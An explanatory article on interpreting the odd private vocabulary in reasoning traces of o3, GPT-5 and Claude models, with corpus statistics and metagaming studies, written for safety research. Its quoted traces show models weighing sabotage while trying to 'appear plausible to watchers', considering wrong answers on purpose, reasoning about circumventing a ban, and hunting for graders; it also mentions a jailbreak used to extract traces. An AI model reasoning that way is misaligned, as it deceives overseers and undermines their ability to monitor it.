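# Working out what a reasoning model's private vocabulary means

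## What the strange words are, and what decoding them requires

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Most of the working is readable English, and people who check AI systems for errors or misconduct rely on that. But some models also use words where no dictionary meaning fits, such as "marinade", "illusions", "vantage" and "disclaim" in the working of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. A word or string used in this way is a *private term*, and a proposed plain-English definition of it is a *gloss*. Researchers have several ways of looking for glosses, but for most private terms they do not yet know whether there is a meaning.

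Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has read a lot of unpublished reasoning from OpenAI's models. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an August 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that the slowest step in an earlier study with OpenAI was probably checking that each apparent case of misconduct had no innocent reading. Private terms make that check harder because a sentence with an undefined word can often be read innocently.

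### Tokens, layers and the reward

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it passes all the text so far through a series of stages called *layers*. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, at every token position and adds its output to a running total at that position, called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the newest position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

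The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Every token in the trace becomes input for the tokens after it. A strange word can therefore affect the answer through its meaning, or merely because an extra token gives the model another round of computation.

OpenAI explains in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that its models learn to produce a long internal chain of thought through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines the purest version for a small puzzle about following chains of arrows. An attempt is a sequence of tokens $\tau = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ with the answer in the last token, and the reward $r(\tau)$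 depends only on $s_L$. Two attempts that end in the same answer therefore earn the same reward, even if one is in ordinary English and the other is half "marinade".

The procedure also does not separate the tokens that earned the score from the rest. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, describes how a useless habit could spread this way. If a model reasons well, happens to repeat a word, and still gets the right answer, training reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning. There is some evidence that this happens. Schoen, commenting on the post, quoted Meta's report on its coding model CWM, in which gibberish usually declined early in training but could grow later, once some gibberish attempts had succeeded.

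Rewarding only the answer allows a model to develop private terms but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model starts from human text, and many training procedures penalise it for moving far from its starting point. A developer can also reward legibility directly. DeepSeek did this with its R1 model by rewarding traces for their share of words in the target language, and reported a slight loss of performance. When a model's terms do drift, knowing that only the answer was rewarded doesn't help predict which words will change or what they will come to mean.

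### What the text looks like

The mildest cases are easy to miss. In an o3 trace that 1a3orn reproduces, the model is weighing whether to sabotage a task and writes: "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." The grammar is normal, and a reader can guess that "watchers" are people who might inspect the work. A stranger example comes from a test in which the model fills in a survey about the powers it would like to have. The interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution read Schoen a line from the trace that is almost a sentence: "Previously, there have been tasks about illusions of survey to choose capabilities". The most extreme cases are strings such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In one trace, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times each, writes "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back",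 and then answers the question in fairly ordinary English.

GPT-5 shares some of this vocabulary. The 2025 report on GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes the line "Now we also must ensure marinade" from a coding task. METR saw "marinade" many times but could not determine what it meant. The same report also shows empty quotation marks in place of a word, as in "But we must ensure to maintain optimizer ' "." Schoen has seen these blanks from GPT-5 onwards, typically at the end of a sentence. A programmer might guess that the missing word here is "state", since "optimizer state" is a stock phrase in machine learning, but there is no word to look up elsewhere and compare.

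Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June reports a rather different kind of drift. It covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic ran an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from across the model's training. In a few training environments, the model's reasoning became illegible over long attempts, with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. It usually became more normal shortly before the model used a tool or replied to a person. The worst environment was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model would start the puzzle in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning, the language gradually became incomprehensible.

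Anthropic prints a long excerpt from the card puzzle without a translation, but parts of it are readable. "K♣→t2" looks like a move of the king of clubs to a place called t2, and "2♣→cell" like a move of the two of clubs to a holding cell. A double arrow pointing left seems to mean "depends on", so building column t8 would depend on moving the king to t2, which would depend on first digging t2 out. The trace lists the contents of the cells as the six of spades "+2", then two cards "+1", then three cards and "FULL", so the puzzle appears to have three cells. Skulls mark the plans that fail. One line includes the German *verdammt* ("damn"), and the excerpt ends in a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH".

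This is shorthand for a game with fixed rules, so an outsider can check a reading against them, but there are no such rules for "marinade". The excerpt is also an extreme case from training. Anthropic writes that the finished model's thinking text is somewhat harder to interpret than that of earlier models, generally because it is "dense, jargon-filled, or telegraphic", and that on rare occasions it contains almost completely illegible passages.

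### The words came early and the loops came late

It is tempting to treat everything odd in o3's traces as one phenomenon with one cause. Schoen's account of the model's training separates two.

Words took on new senses during capabilities training, the long stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at problem-solving ability. Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), compared snapshots of o3 from a part of this stretch, before any safety training. They found that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, then became more common and came to refer more often to some overseer outside the scenario the model was working on. This change in what a word is used to mean over the course of training is *semantic drift*. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms because they are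 normal words in normal-looking sentences.

The long repetitions arise later in training. After capabilities training, OpenAI gave its o-series models safety training in which they learn the text of written safety specifications and learn to reason about them explicitly before answering. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this method. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that loops of the "disclaim disclaim illusions" type are relatively infrequent in traces from before this stage. Schoen had at first blamed capabilities training for the loops too, but changed his mind after he gained access to the earlier snapshots. This evidence compares stages of one model's training, so it is better evidence of when the loops arose than of why. Nobody has published a controlled run that shows what in the safety training would cause a model to repeat itself.

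The same word can have both working and degenerate uses. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that "illusions" and its relatives also became far more frequent during capabilities training, from a starting rate close to that of web text from 2017. Per token of reasoning, they were more common on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, than on alignment tests. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, Schoen posted a trace from before safety training that contains the line "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". The looping came late. A sample from the finished o3 therefore mixes working uses of a word with degenerate ones, and anyone trying to decode the word may find that an average over the whole sample describes neither.

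### One sense, several senses, or none

A private term either has one stable sense, has several senses that depend on context, or is *filler*, meaning that its particular wording carries no content. Filler may still give the model useful extra computation, but this is disputed.

"Craft" plausibly has a stable meaning. OpenAI's models write their reasoning in one channel, called analysis, and their answer in another, called final. Schoen observes that "let's craft" tends to appear when the model switches from reasoning to answering, and that the phrase has lasted through several generations of models.

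"Illusions" looks more like a term with several senses. When pressed for a definition, Schoen said he could follow only the uses closest to English, such as giving the illusion of passing a test. The word never seems to mean something wholly unrelated, like "truck", but it does not consistently mean concealment either. The pair "disclaim illusions" is sometimes more coherent than "illusions" alone. A proper name can also have several senses. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found o3 using "Redwood", from the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

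The loops are the obvious candidates for filler. 1a3orn suggests two ways filler could arise. It could be an accidental by-product of training with no function, or a run of empty words could help the model get unstuck by pushing old lines of thought further back in the text. 1a3orn also lists deliberate concealment as a possible cause of strange text. Schoen would bet that the repetitive material is much closer to noise than to a hidden code, though with some signal in it.

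A single excerpt rarely settles which answer is right. For example, the sentence "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance" raises an objection to the model's preceding argument that its testers could not tell a cunning model from an incompetent one. "Overshadow parted illusions" appears where a person might write "there is a catch", which suggests that the phrase has a meaning. But the objection reads just as well without those three words, as one would expect if they were filler.

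The answer may also differ from one occurrence of a word to the next. Schoen guesses informally that the words first multiplied for no good reason, and that the model then sometimes found a use for them. He estimates that about a third of the uses make sense. This is one reader's impression rather than a count, though he has had unusual access. If it is even roughly right, any definition of "illusions" needs a rule for when it applies.

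### What a good gloss must do

Nearly any sentence can be made to yield a plausible definition after the fact, so a gloss needs tests that it could fail.

A gloss should predict new uses of a word, and one gloss from the card puzzle does not. *The Day an AI Invented Its Own Language*, a post on the software company NashTech's blog, identifies the puzzle as the solitaire game FreeCell, a name the system card never uses, and translates "K♣→t2" as moving the king into free cell number two. That fits this move but not the rest of the excerpt, which uses "cell" for the holding cells and mentions t6 and t8, although the blog says the game has only four cells. Reading "t" as a column of cards fits all of these uses and also explains why the model talks of digging t2 out.

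Substitution can test a proposed meaning. If "marinade" means "requirement", then swapping in "requirement" in a trace and letting the model continue from there should leave the spread of its answers roughly unchanged. The test needs a control, because if "marinade" is filler, neither "requirement" nor an unrelated word like "bicycle" will change the answers. The result supports the proposed meaning only if "requirement" preserves the model's behaviour and the unrelated word disrupts it.

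Finally, a definition should agree with the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each position in the text. If the model processes "marinade" as "requirement", its activations at "marinade" should resemble those at "requirement" in similar sentences more than those at other words that would fit there. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since words on the same topic tend to have similar activations even when their meanings differ. But this test guards against a different mistake from the other tests, which is accepting a definition that makes sense to human readers but corresponds to nothing in the model's computation.

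### Who can study what

Applying these tests to o3 or GPT-5 requires the raw traces, the activations, and the ability to edit the traces and restart the model. Outsiders mostly have none of these. The public sees summaries of the traces written by another model, which obscure the strange vocabulary. Schoen described side-by-side examples in which the trace contained a complaint that a task was annoying, while the summary presented the task as an exciting challenge.

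Developers give selected evaluators more access, but on the developers' terms. METR read reasoning traces from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and found limited evidence that they contained less non-standard language than GPT-5's. In 2026 OpenAI gave METR raw traces from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both evaluations took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published reports. Apollo has access through its joint work with OpenAI, which has released some full o3 transcripts. Researchers also extracted a collection of traces from commercial models with a jailbreak that no longer works. All of this material is text, so it helps with prediction but not with work that requires activations.

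Researchers in such a collaboration can work on o3's activations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report steering the model (adding a chosen pattern to its activations) to see whether it would behave as if it were not being tested. The results were mixed, and the experiment was not about vocabulary. When asked in August 2026 what interpretability had revealed about the private terms, Schoen said his group had no public results.

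The natural way round this would be to use an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose activations anyone can therefore inspect. OpenAI has released one, gpt-oss-120b, but Schoen reports that it does not show the vocabulary, and he does not know why. Researchers who want activations have to use stand-ins, either open models that write other kinds of odd text or models they have trained to use a code the researchers designed. DeepSeek's R1 is a candidate for the first kind, although its users disagree about how often its traces are hard to read. Success on a stand-in is evidence that a method can work, but it does not show that the method would decode "marinade", which only someone with access to o3 or GPT-5 can test.

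## Finding the words and inferring their senses from context

Outsiders get at most text from o3 or GPT-5, but inferring an unknown word's meaning from context requires only text. Someone reading a foreign newspaper does this by guessing what a recurring word means from the words around it, then checking the guess against the next article. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of writing, have turned this habit into a procedure that also works on reasoning traces. The analyst counts the words in the traces and lists those that are much more common there than in human writing. The analyst then collects every use of each listed word with its surrounding text, sets some uses aside, sorts the rest into senses, and tests those senses on the uses set aside.

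Counting the words is easy and fairly reliable, but inferring their meanings from the counts is much harder. Researchers have convincingly interpreted a few of the words o3 and GPT-5 use and partly interpreted a larger number, but they have not produced a dictionary.

### Counting

Suppose a word occurs $a$ times in a collection of traces that is $N_1$ tokens long, and $b$ times in a reference collection that is $N_2$ tokens long. The *rate ratio* is

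$$R = \frac{a/N_1}{b/N_2}.$$

Take an invented word with 500 uses per million tokens in the traces and 2 per million in web text. Its ratio is 250.

A ratio takes no account of how much text lies behind it. Five uses in a single trace of 10,000 tokens also come to 500 per million, and they might all sit in one odd paragraph. The *log-likelihood score* corrects for this. It starts from the number of uses each collection would contain if the word were equally common in both,

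$$E_1 = N_1\,\frac{a+b}{N_1+N_2}, \qquad E_2 = N_2\,\frac{a+b}{N_1+N_2},$$

and measures how far the real counts are from those numbers:

$$G^2 = 2\left(a \ln\frac{a}{E_1} + b \ln\frac{b}{E_2}\right).$$

If both invented collections are a million tokens long, the expected count is 251 of the 502 uses in each. The traces contribute $500 \ln(500/251)$, about 344.6, and the web text contributes $2 \ln(2/251)$, about −9.7. Doubling the sum gives a score of about 670. With only five uses in 10,000 trace tokens and the same web text, the ratio is still 250, but the score drops to about 38.

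The usual standard for these scores assumes that each use of a word is an independent event, which isn't true within a trace. Under that assumption, a word with no real difference in frequency between the collections would score above 10.8 only about once in a thousand times, so even 38 looks decisive. But a model that has just written "illusions" is much more likely to write it again, and a single long loop can produce a huge score. So the analyst should also count how many separate traces contain the word. This count distinguishes a word that is part of the model's vocabulary, with perhaps 500 uses across 300 traces, from one that the model repeated 500 times while stuck in a single trace.

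The choice of reference text matters at least as much as the formula. Traces are about code, equations and instructions, so a comparison with general web text will put words like "JSON" and "submit" on the list next to "marinade". An analyst can remove many of these by comparing the traces with human solutions to the same problems, or with another model's traces. Traces from an earlier snapshot of the same model on the same tasks are even better, because the topic can't explain a difference. The advantage of old web text over all of these is that it is free of any language model's habits. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that his group chose text from 2017 because it predates large language models.

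Word counts also depend on which forms are treated as one word. Linguists normally merge "overshadow" with "overshadows", but in OpenAI's models "overshadow" is a single token, while "overshadows" is split into three different tokens. Training could therefore make one form far more frequent without affecting the other, so it is safer to count them both together and separately. A program that strips out punctuation before counting would miss GPT-5's blanks, because they consist only of quotation marks.

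Some oddities can be found without a reference collection, because a program can recognise Chinese or Cyrillic characters directly. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that Apollo measured how often such characters appeared in the reasoning of a near-final version of that coding model. It found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones in English sentences, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. These words are much easier to decode than "marinade" because a bilingual reader can check whether the dictionary meaning fits the sentence, and Apollo's description suggests that it often does.

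### What the outlier list caught and what it missed

Apollo and OpenAI ran the comparison with 2017 web text for an earlier joint paper on training models not to scheme, and used it again in *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, published on 16 March 2026. The comparison picks out extreme outliers such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which also fill the degenerate loops. A reader of the earlier paper, commenting on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours*, says "overshadow" appears at up to 60,000 times its web-text rate.

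Only a word that is rare in web text can have a ratio as high as 60,000. A word with more than about 17 uses per million tokens in web text would need more than a million uses per million tokens in the traces, which is impossible. If "overshadow" had one use per ten million tokens in web text (an invented figure), a ratio of 60,000 would mean 6,000 uses per million in the traces, or 0.6% of everything the model wrote. That is a high rate for one word, but lower than the ratio suggests. The plain rate is therefore a better measure of how much of a trace is in private vocabulary.

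A participant in the same discussion had guessed that published examples of o3's odd language were so heavily selected that readers were seeing the strangest one in a thousand. After seeing the rates, the participant withdrew the guess and agreed that the odd words are very common, while still suspecting that the traces people get to read are hand-picked. Schoen replied that the earlier paper almost always printed randomly chosen examples alongside the selected ones. Selecting examples hardly affects the count, but it matters a good deal for inferring meanings, because a reader who sees "overshadow" only in tests of deception will tend to find a meaning related to deception.

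The list missed "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which OpenAI's researchers found only by reading traces at length. The biggest change was in what the words referred to, which a count doesn't measure.

A word's meaning can change even while its frequency stays stable. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) measures this on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, and on PTT, a Taiwanese forum for people. The study represents each word by a vector built from its neighbours, then divides the angular change between the early and late vectors by a baseline for the platform. On MoltBook, words whose frequency stabilised scored 1.205, against 1.729 for words that were falling out of use. Several of the stable words nevertheless changed as much as the declining ones. "Moltspay", for example, kept its frequency while its neighbours changed from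 payment systems to unrelated command-line tools. The data are posts rather than reasoning traces, and each group has only three to six words, so the study can illustrate the problem but can't establish how common it is in o3. An analyst who wants to find another word like "watchers" should still compare neighbours as well as counts across training snapshots.

### Collecting and sorting the uses

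Once a word is on the list, the analyst gathers every occurrence with perhaps a sentence or two on either side. The simplest summary of such a collection is a table of *collocates*, the words that turn up near the term more often than chance would predict. The usual measure is *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI. For a term $w$ and a neighbour $c$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

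where $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are the shares of positions that the two words occupy and $p(w,c)$ is the share of positions where they occur together. A PMI of zero means that they meet as often as chance would bring them together, and each additional point doubles the excess.

Suppose that a million tokens contain "marinade" 500 times and "ensure" 2,000 times. By chance, "ensure" would come directly before "marinade" about once. If the pair actually occurs 40 times, its PMI is $\log_2 40$, or about 5.3. This would suggest that "marinade" means some condition or result, since those are what people usually ensure. But PMI is misleadingly high for rare pairs. A word that occurs only once, and happens to come directly before "marinade", gets a PMI of about 11. Analysts therefore exclude pairs that occur fewer than a set number of times.

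Repetition is a bigger problem because it can make a stock phrase look like evidence of a word's meaning. In one set of o3 transcripts, from a test of whether the model would underperform on purpose, a reader counted 114 uses of "marinade", 100 of them in the phrase "—they parted disclaim marinade". A PMI table for these transcripts would show "disclaim" and "parted" as very strong collocates, and an analyst might conclude that marinade is something one disclaims. Counting the phrase only once leaves at most 15 different contexts, a small sample for a word that may have several senses. The phrase is still interesting in itself, since pure padding would have no obvious reason to keep the same word order 100 times.

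After removing duplicates, the analyst sorts the remaining uses into groups. A person can sort a few dozen uses by reading them, but for thousands, a program can convert each passage into a vector and cluster the vectors that lie close together. *Global CoT analysis* does something similar with whole sentences. It takes many traces that one model wrote for one prompt and groups near-repetitions such as "1+2=3" and "2+1=3", which compresses the traces into a map of recurring steps. To find senses, the program would have to group uses of a single word instead. It would also need traces from many prompts, or the clusters would follow the topics of the tasks.

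Sorting five uses of "vantage" by hand gives two plausible senses and one use that fits neither. In a trace where o3 was forbidden to use code and considered doing so anyway, it wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation". In the survey about extra powers, it wrote "let's inspect vantage of conversation". Something like "the visible record" fits both. A little later in the survey trace, o3 wrote "from vantage of myself", which is close to the English "from my vantage point" and needs a second sense, "point of view". In a trace on a chemistry question, "Let's create vantage: For chair of cyclohexanone" could mean setting up a way of looking at the molecule, which is a looser use of the second sense. "Let's vantage illusions parted", from the same trace, uses the word as a verb, and neither sense explains it. That use comes from the kind of passage in which o3 was starting to loop.

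Grammar can help with the sorting. In the released o3 transcripts, "overshadow" sometimes behaves like an ordinary verb, as when developer instructions overshadow the user's because they rank higher, and sometimes like a noun, as in "They may test overshadow." A reader of the same transcripts noticed that "illusions" and "marinade" never changed form to fit the sentence. A word that does change form probably has some role in its sentence. An unchanging form is weaker evidence that a word has no role, because many English words have only one form.

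### How "watchers" came to mean someone outside

The best published evidence for what any private term means concerns "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". It comes from a study of *metagaming*, OpenAI's name for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's story. The researchers ran the same five tests on each of several snapshots from part of o3's capabilities training. In one test, the model fills in the survey about powers and then must give a copy to a safety review board. In another, a high score has consequences that the model may want to avoid. The other three give it a chance to falsify a log, to claim success on an impossible coding task, and to cheat a partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

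The study classified every use of the three words, and of "reward", by whether it referred to something inside or outside the scenario. The share referring to something outside grew with training. In Schoen's account to The Cognitive Revolution, a "scoreboard" or "watcher" might at first be the part of the scenario that checks the answer to the problem at hand. Later, the watchers are people who may judge how the model answers in general.

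Comparing snapshots on the same tasks is a better design than a comparison with web text, because a change of topic can't explain the trend. OpenAI found that explicit talk of "reward" rose across the tests and that the model also began to search its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. A model that searches for a grader is probably using words like "reward" to refer to something. This evidence supports the reading of "reward" more directly than that of "aggregator", because the post doesn't connect the search to the other words.

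The labelling is the weak point. Schoen recalls that a model judged what each use of "watchers" referred to, and the post gives no figure for how often a human reader agreed. A steady rate of mistakes would blur the trend without creating it, but the rate may have changed during training. Over the same stretch of training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. A labeller reading a later trace would see much more talk of tests and graders around the word, and might decide for that reason alone that "watchers" referred to someone outside the scenario. Someone with the traces could check this by replacing "watchers" with a made-up word before labelling, and by having people label a random sample without knowing which snapshot each passage came from.

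The line between inside and outside a scenario has also been challenged. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical LessWrong post, argues that a language model only ever receives tokens, and that any capable model will reason about where they came from. On this view, there is no separate "scenario" with a "narrative" that an overseer could stand outside, only what the prompt's writer had in mind. Schoen agreed that the concepts need better definitions but thought the distinction was still clear in many cases, such as when a model on an ordinary capabilities test decides not to cheat because something may be monitoring its actions.

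Schoen's example is clear enough, but o3's line about "watchers" who "might run tests" is harder to classify. Hidden tests are a normal part of coding tasks, so these watchers could be inside or outside the scenario, depending on what the prompt said. The overall trend could hold even with many borderline cases like this, but the exact percentages would depend on how the labeller classified them. The percentages would also depend on which tests the researchers chose. They made that choice for technical reasons and say there is no principled reason to average over those tests.

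The meaning of "Redwood" drifted in a different way. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. OpenAI's post suggests that this may not always be a factual mistake, because o3 uses the name so loosely. "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI" across the five tests. The commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* puts its peak rate at 350 per million reasoning tokens, not far below the rate for the invented word in the example above.

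Uses of "Redwood" vary from one test to another but mostly relate to deception, evaluation or alignment. In one trace, o3's reasoning raises the possibility that a dataset comes from "Redwood RL research" about exploiting oversight, which Redwood Research could have made. Other uses attach the name to things like "PharmaQualityBot" or "Mine Safety", and tend to appear when the model is recalling similar tasks that it may have invented. A gloss such as "the sort of people who build tests like this" fits more of the cases than the organisation's name does. It also changes what a monitor should conclude from a trace, because a model that writes "this is from Redwood" may be expressing a general suspicion that it is in a test, with no particular belief about who wrote it.

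### Trying a reading on new uses

To test a set of senses on new uses, the analyst should hold back whole traces rather than single uses, since two uses from one loop are nearly copies and the second would confirm whatever the analyst made of the first. Two people then apply the written definitions to the held-back uses without consulting each other. Raw agreement between them is misleading when one sense dominates, so the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

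$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of uses on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose, to invent another case, that they agree on 80% of the uses and each of them chooses "outside the scenario" 70% of the time. Chance alone would give $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ agreement, and kappa is only about 0.52. The readers are doing better than guessing, but the definitions still leave a lot to personal judgement.

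No one has published a test of this kind for o3's vocabulary as a whole. Trying some of the proposed readings on other traces gives mixed results.

Schoen reads phrases like "let's craft message to final" as marking the switch to the answer. If that is right, "craft" should cluster near the end of the reasoning. Anyone with a few hundred complete traces could check this by plotting the word's position, without having to judge what it means. But the reading is very close to the English verb, so we wouldn't learn much about the stranger words from its success.

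"Parted" is stranger, but its meaning is clear in at least one place. In the trace about forbidden code, o3 writes that using code "is parted of conversation", where the obvious reading is "part". That reading doesn't work everywhere. In "vantage illusions parted", "part" makes no more sense than "parted".

"Myself" is unusual because o3 sometimes explains it in passing. Schoen thinks it refers to the persona that does the reasoning, as opposed to the ChatGPT that addresses the user, and he has seen traces in which the model writes "myself" and adds "the analysis channel" in brackets. In the prisoner's dilemma test, o3 reasons that its opponent is probably ChatGPT, that ChatGPT's training will make it cooperate, and that "Myself" can therefore defect. But the trace about forbidden code contains both "Myself (analysis channel) is internal" and, soon after, "Myself as ChatGPT may circumvent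 that", which equates the two personas that Schoen distinguishes. OpenAI's system prompts also begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, which makes the two names harder to separate. Another reader of o3's traces once held the same theory but became less sure of it, because "I" or "we" could replace most of the uses outside the loops. The prisoner's dilemma traces are the best evidence for Schoen's reading, and only a few of them are public.

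"Gloom" comes from traces that researchers extracted from commercial models. Schoen cites a passage in which the model writes that it has no solution, then "Gloom", and moves on. He takes it to be the opposite of a positive word, which the interview's automatic transcript gives as "mania". If he is right, "gloom" should follow dead ends and almost never follow a success. It might instead be a kind of punctuation that marks the end of an approach, whatever the mood, in which case it should appear whenever the model changes approach, including after a partial success. A search through the extracted traces could distinguish the two readings.

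"Illusions" is harder to interpret. In an alignment test, the uses closest to English suggest faking or concealment. But the word is even more frequent on GPQA's science questions, where there is nobody to deceive, and it's hard to see how a gloss based on concealment would explain those uses. In the trace from the powers survey, o3 writes "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test" at one point, and puts "makes illusions" after a mention of internet access at another. Both times the phrase is an aside that interrupts the sentence, and "makes sense" would fit there as well as anything to do with deception. That reading is a guess from two examples, though many glosses of "illusions" rest on about as little evidence.

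METR could not decode "marinade", even with far more instances to compare than the two described here. In the line METR printed from GPT-5's coding task, "must ensure marinade" is followed by a colon and then 'calls openai gpt-3.5-turbo-0125', which is something the finished program has to do. "Requirement" fits, and GPT-5 gave much the same definition when a user asked for one, but "compatibility" and "the following" fit too. In the o3 trace on the chemistry question, a line consists of just "Let's marinade." "Requirement" is impossible there, and the natural reading is "let's think it over", from the idea of leaving something to soak. Perhaps the word has two senses, or means different things in o3 and GPT-5, or means nothing in one of the two places.

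### Where the surrounding text runs out

More traces would help with some of these problems, such as checking whether "craft" really comes late and whether "gloom" really follows failure. They won't separate glosses that predict the same surroundings. "Requirement", "constraint", "condition" and "check" can all follow "must ensure" and precede a colon, so a million more examples of that pattern wouldn't show which gloss is right. The model itself may not distinguish between them. OpenAI found that o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" somewhat interchangeably, and in one trace it called the same setting both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". When a model uses words this loosely, an exact English equivalent would be more precise than the word itself. A broad gloss, such as "something the result must satisfy", may be the most that the contexts can support.

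Another limit is the reader's own bias. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen warned of a streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to see, in his own English-like readings of "illusions". An English speaker notices when the word has something like its ordinary meaning and passes over cases where it might mean something else. This biases the gloss towards the dictionary definition and also skews the reader's sense of how often the word is meaningful. Schoen's informal estimate that such terms make sense about a third of the time is subject to this bias. The true share could be higher if some of the opaque uses follow a rule that nobody has spotted, or lower because a random word will sometimes seem to fit its sentence.

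The estimate also shows how misleading a selective test can be. Suppose a word appears 90 times and a reader can follow 30 of those uses. A gloss that explains all 30 would look perfect in a report that printed only those, but it would fail on the other 60. The held-back uses should therefore be a random sample drawn from all uses, including those in loops. The analyst also needs a label for "no reading fits" and has to be willing to use it.

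A language model can sort thousands of uses, but it has the same bias towards dictionary meanings because it has learned mostly from ordinary English. It may also have been trained on public discussion of o3's vocabulary and repeat a published guess as if it had inferred it from the passage. Asking it whether "watchers" refers to an overseer also suggests an answer. Two labellers from the same developer may agree because they share these expectations, so a high kappa between them is weaker evidence for the labels than the same kappa between a model and a careful human reader. Replacing the term with a made-up word, as with "watchers", is an easy precaution. If the label stays the same, the surrounding text was enough to fix the sense, whereas a changed label shows that the labeller was relying on the English word.

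Careful readers sometimes disagree about the same sentence. In a trace where o3 considers getting some answers wrong on purpose, it writes "But we can elegantly pick overshadow to appear not incompetent". One reader argued that the sentence reads better without "overshadow" and took this as a sign that the word was padding. Another read it as a noun standing for one of the available choices, which the model picks to look competent enough. Both readings are grammatical and fit the rest of the trace. Reading more of the surrounding text is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because the text would look the same whether or not the word means anything.

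## Asking the model to define its own words

When the surrounding text doesn't make a word's meaning clear, the obvious next step is to ask the model that wrote it. Anyone with access to the model can do this in a minute. The model often gives a clear, confident definition, but that definition may only be a guess.

### GPT-5 explains "marinade"

In the LessWrong thread *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, Mahajan argued that GPT-5's traces were harder to understand at a glance than those of OpenAI's earlier o1. In the replies, one user described asking GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, what "marinade" meant. The user told the model that the word came from its chain of thought in another context and that it used the word frequently. The user must also have supplied METR's line about calling gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, because GPT-5's answer included an interpretation of it.

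GPT-5 replied that "marinade" was its shorthand for a hard requirement, something that must be "baked into" the solution. On this reading, "ensure marinade: X" means "make sure X is included", so METR's line means that the code has to call gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. GPT-5 added that it sometimes also used the word to mean "soak the model in context" when setting up a prompt. The summary of its reasoning listed "mandate", "must-have" and "invariant" as near-equivalents.

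The user who posted this answer thought GPT-5 might have invented it afterwards, especially since the model was answering in a different chat from the one that produced the trace. Another user ran a similar prompt several times. Some answers resembled the first one ("must keep"), but others were closer to "let this soak in", and many were unrelated. This user concluded that GPT-5 was guessing. Someone else showed o3 five of its own odd words and asked what special meaning they might have, but this didn't work at all.

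A model that defines a word differently each time may be guessing, but the word may also have more than one sense. The definition "let this soak in" fits the line "Let's marinade." in o3's chemistry trace. However, a guess based on the ordinary English word would probably also involve soaking, and a second sense wouldn't explain the many unrelated answers. Anyone with enough GPT-5 traces could easily check GPT-5's claim that it uses the word when setting up prompts.

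Another participant in the thread proposed better prompts. The first is "In the sentence below, what does marinade mean?" It leaves out the claim that GPT-5 uses the word frequently, a claim that invites the model to supply a meaning. The second reproduces METR's passage up to "Now we also must ensure marinade", adds "meaning...", and has the model finish the sentence. This removes the words after the colon in the original, which are the strongest clue that "marinade" means a requirement. If GPT-5 still continued with something like "a requirement", that would be better evidence than its first answer. Nobody in the thread reported trying it.

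Outsiders could only paste that passage into an ordinary message, which may matter because GPT-5 uses the word in its analysis channel. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution that if you ask the model in its final channel about the words it keeps using in its reasoning, it denies ever having heard of them. He also recalled a trace in which the model writes that it needs to get "marinade" out of its brain. This unprompted comment describes the word as a nuisance rather than a useful term, but it comes from the kind of trace in which the model is stuck in a loop, so it may not apply to uses outside such loops.

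### Where a definition can come from

In a new conversation, GPT-5 has only the user's message and its own parameters, not its activations from the original trace. If training gave "marinade" a stable role in GPT-5's reasoning, the parameters must encode that role, and the definition might draw on it. Or GPT-5 might infer a meaning from the passage, as any other reader would.

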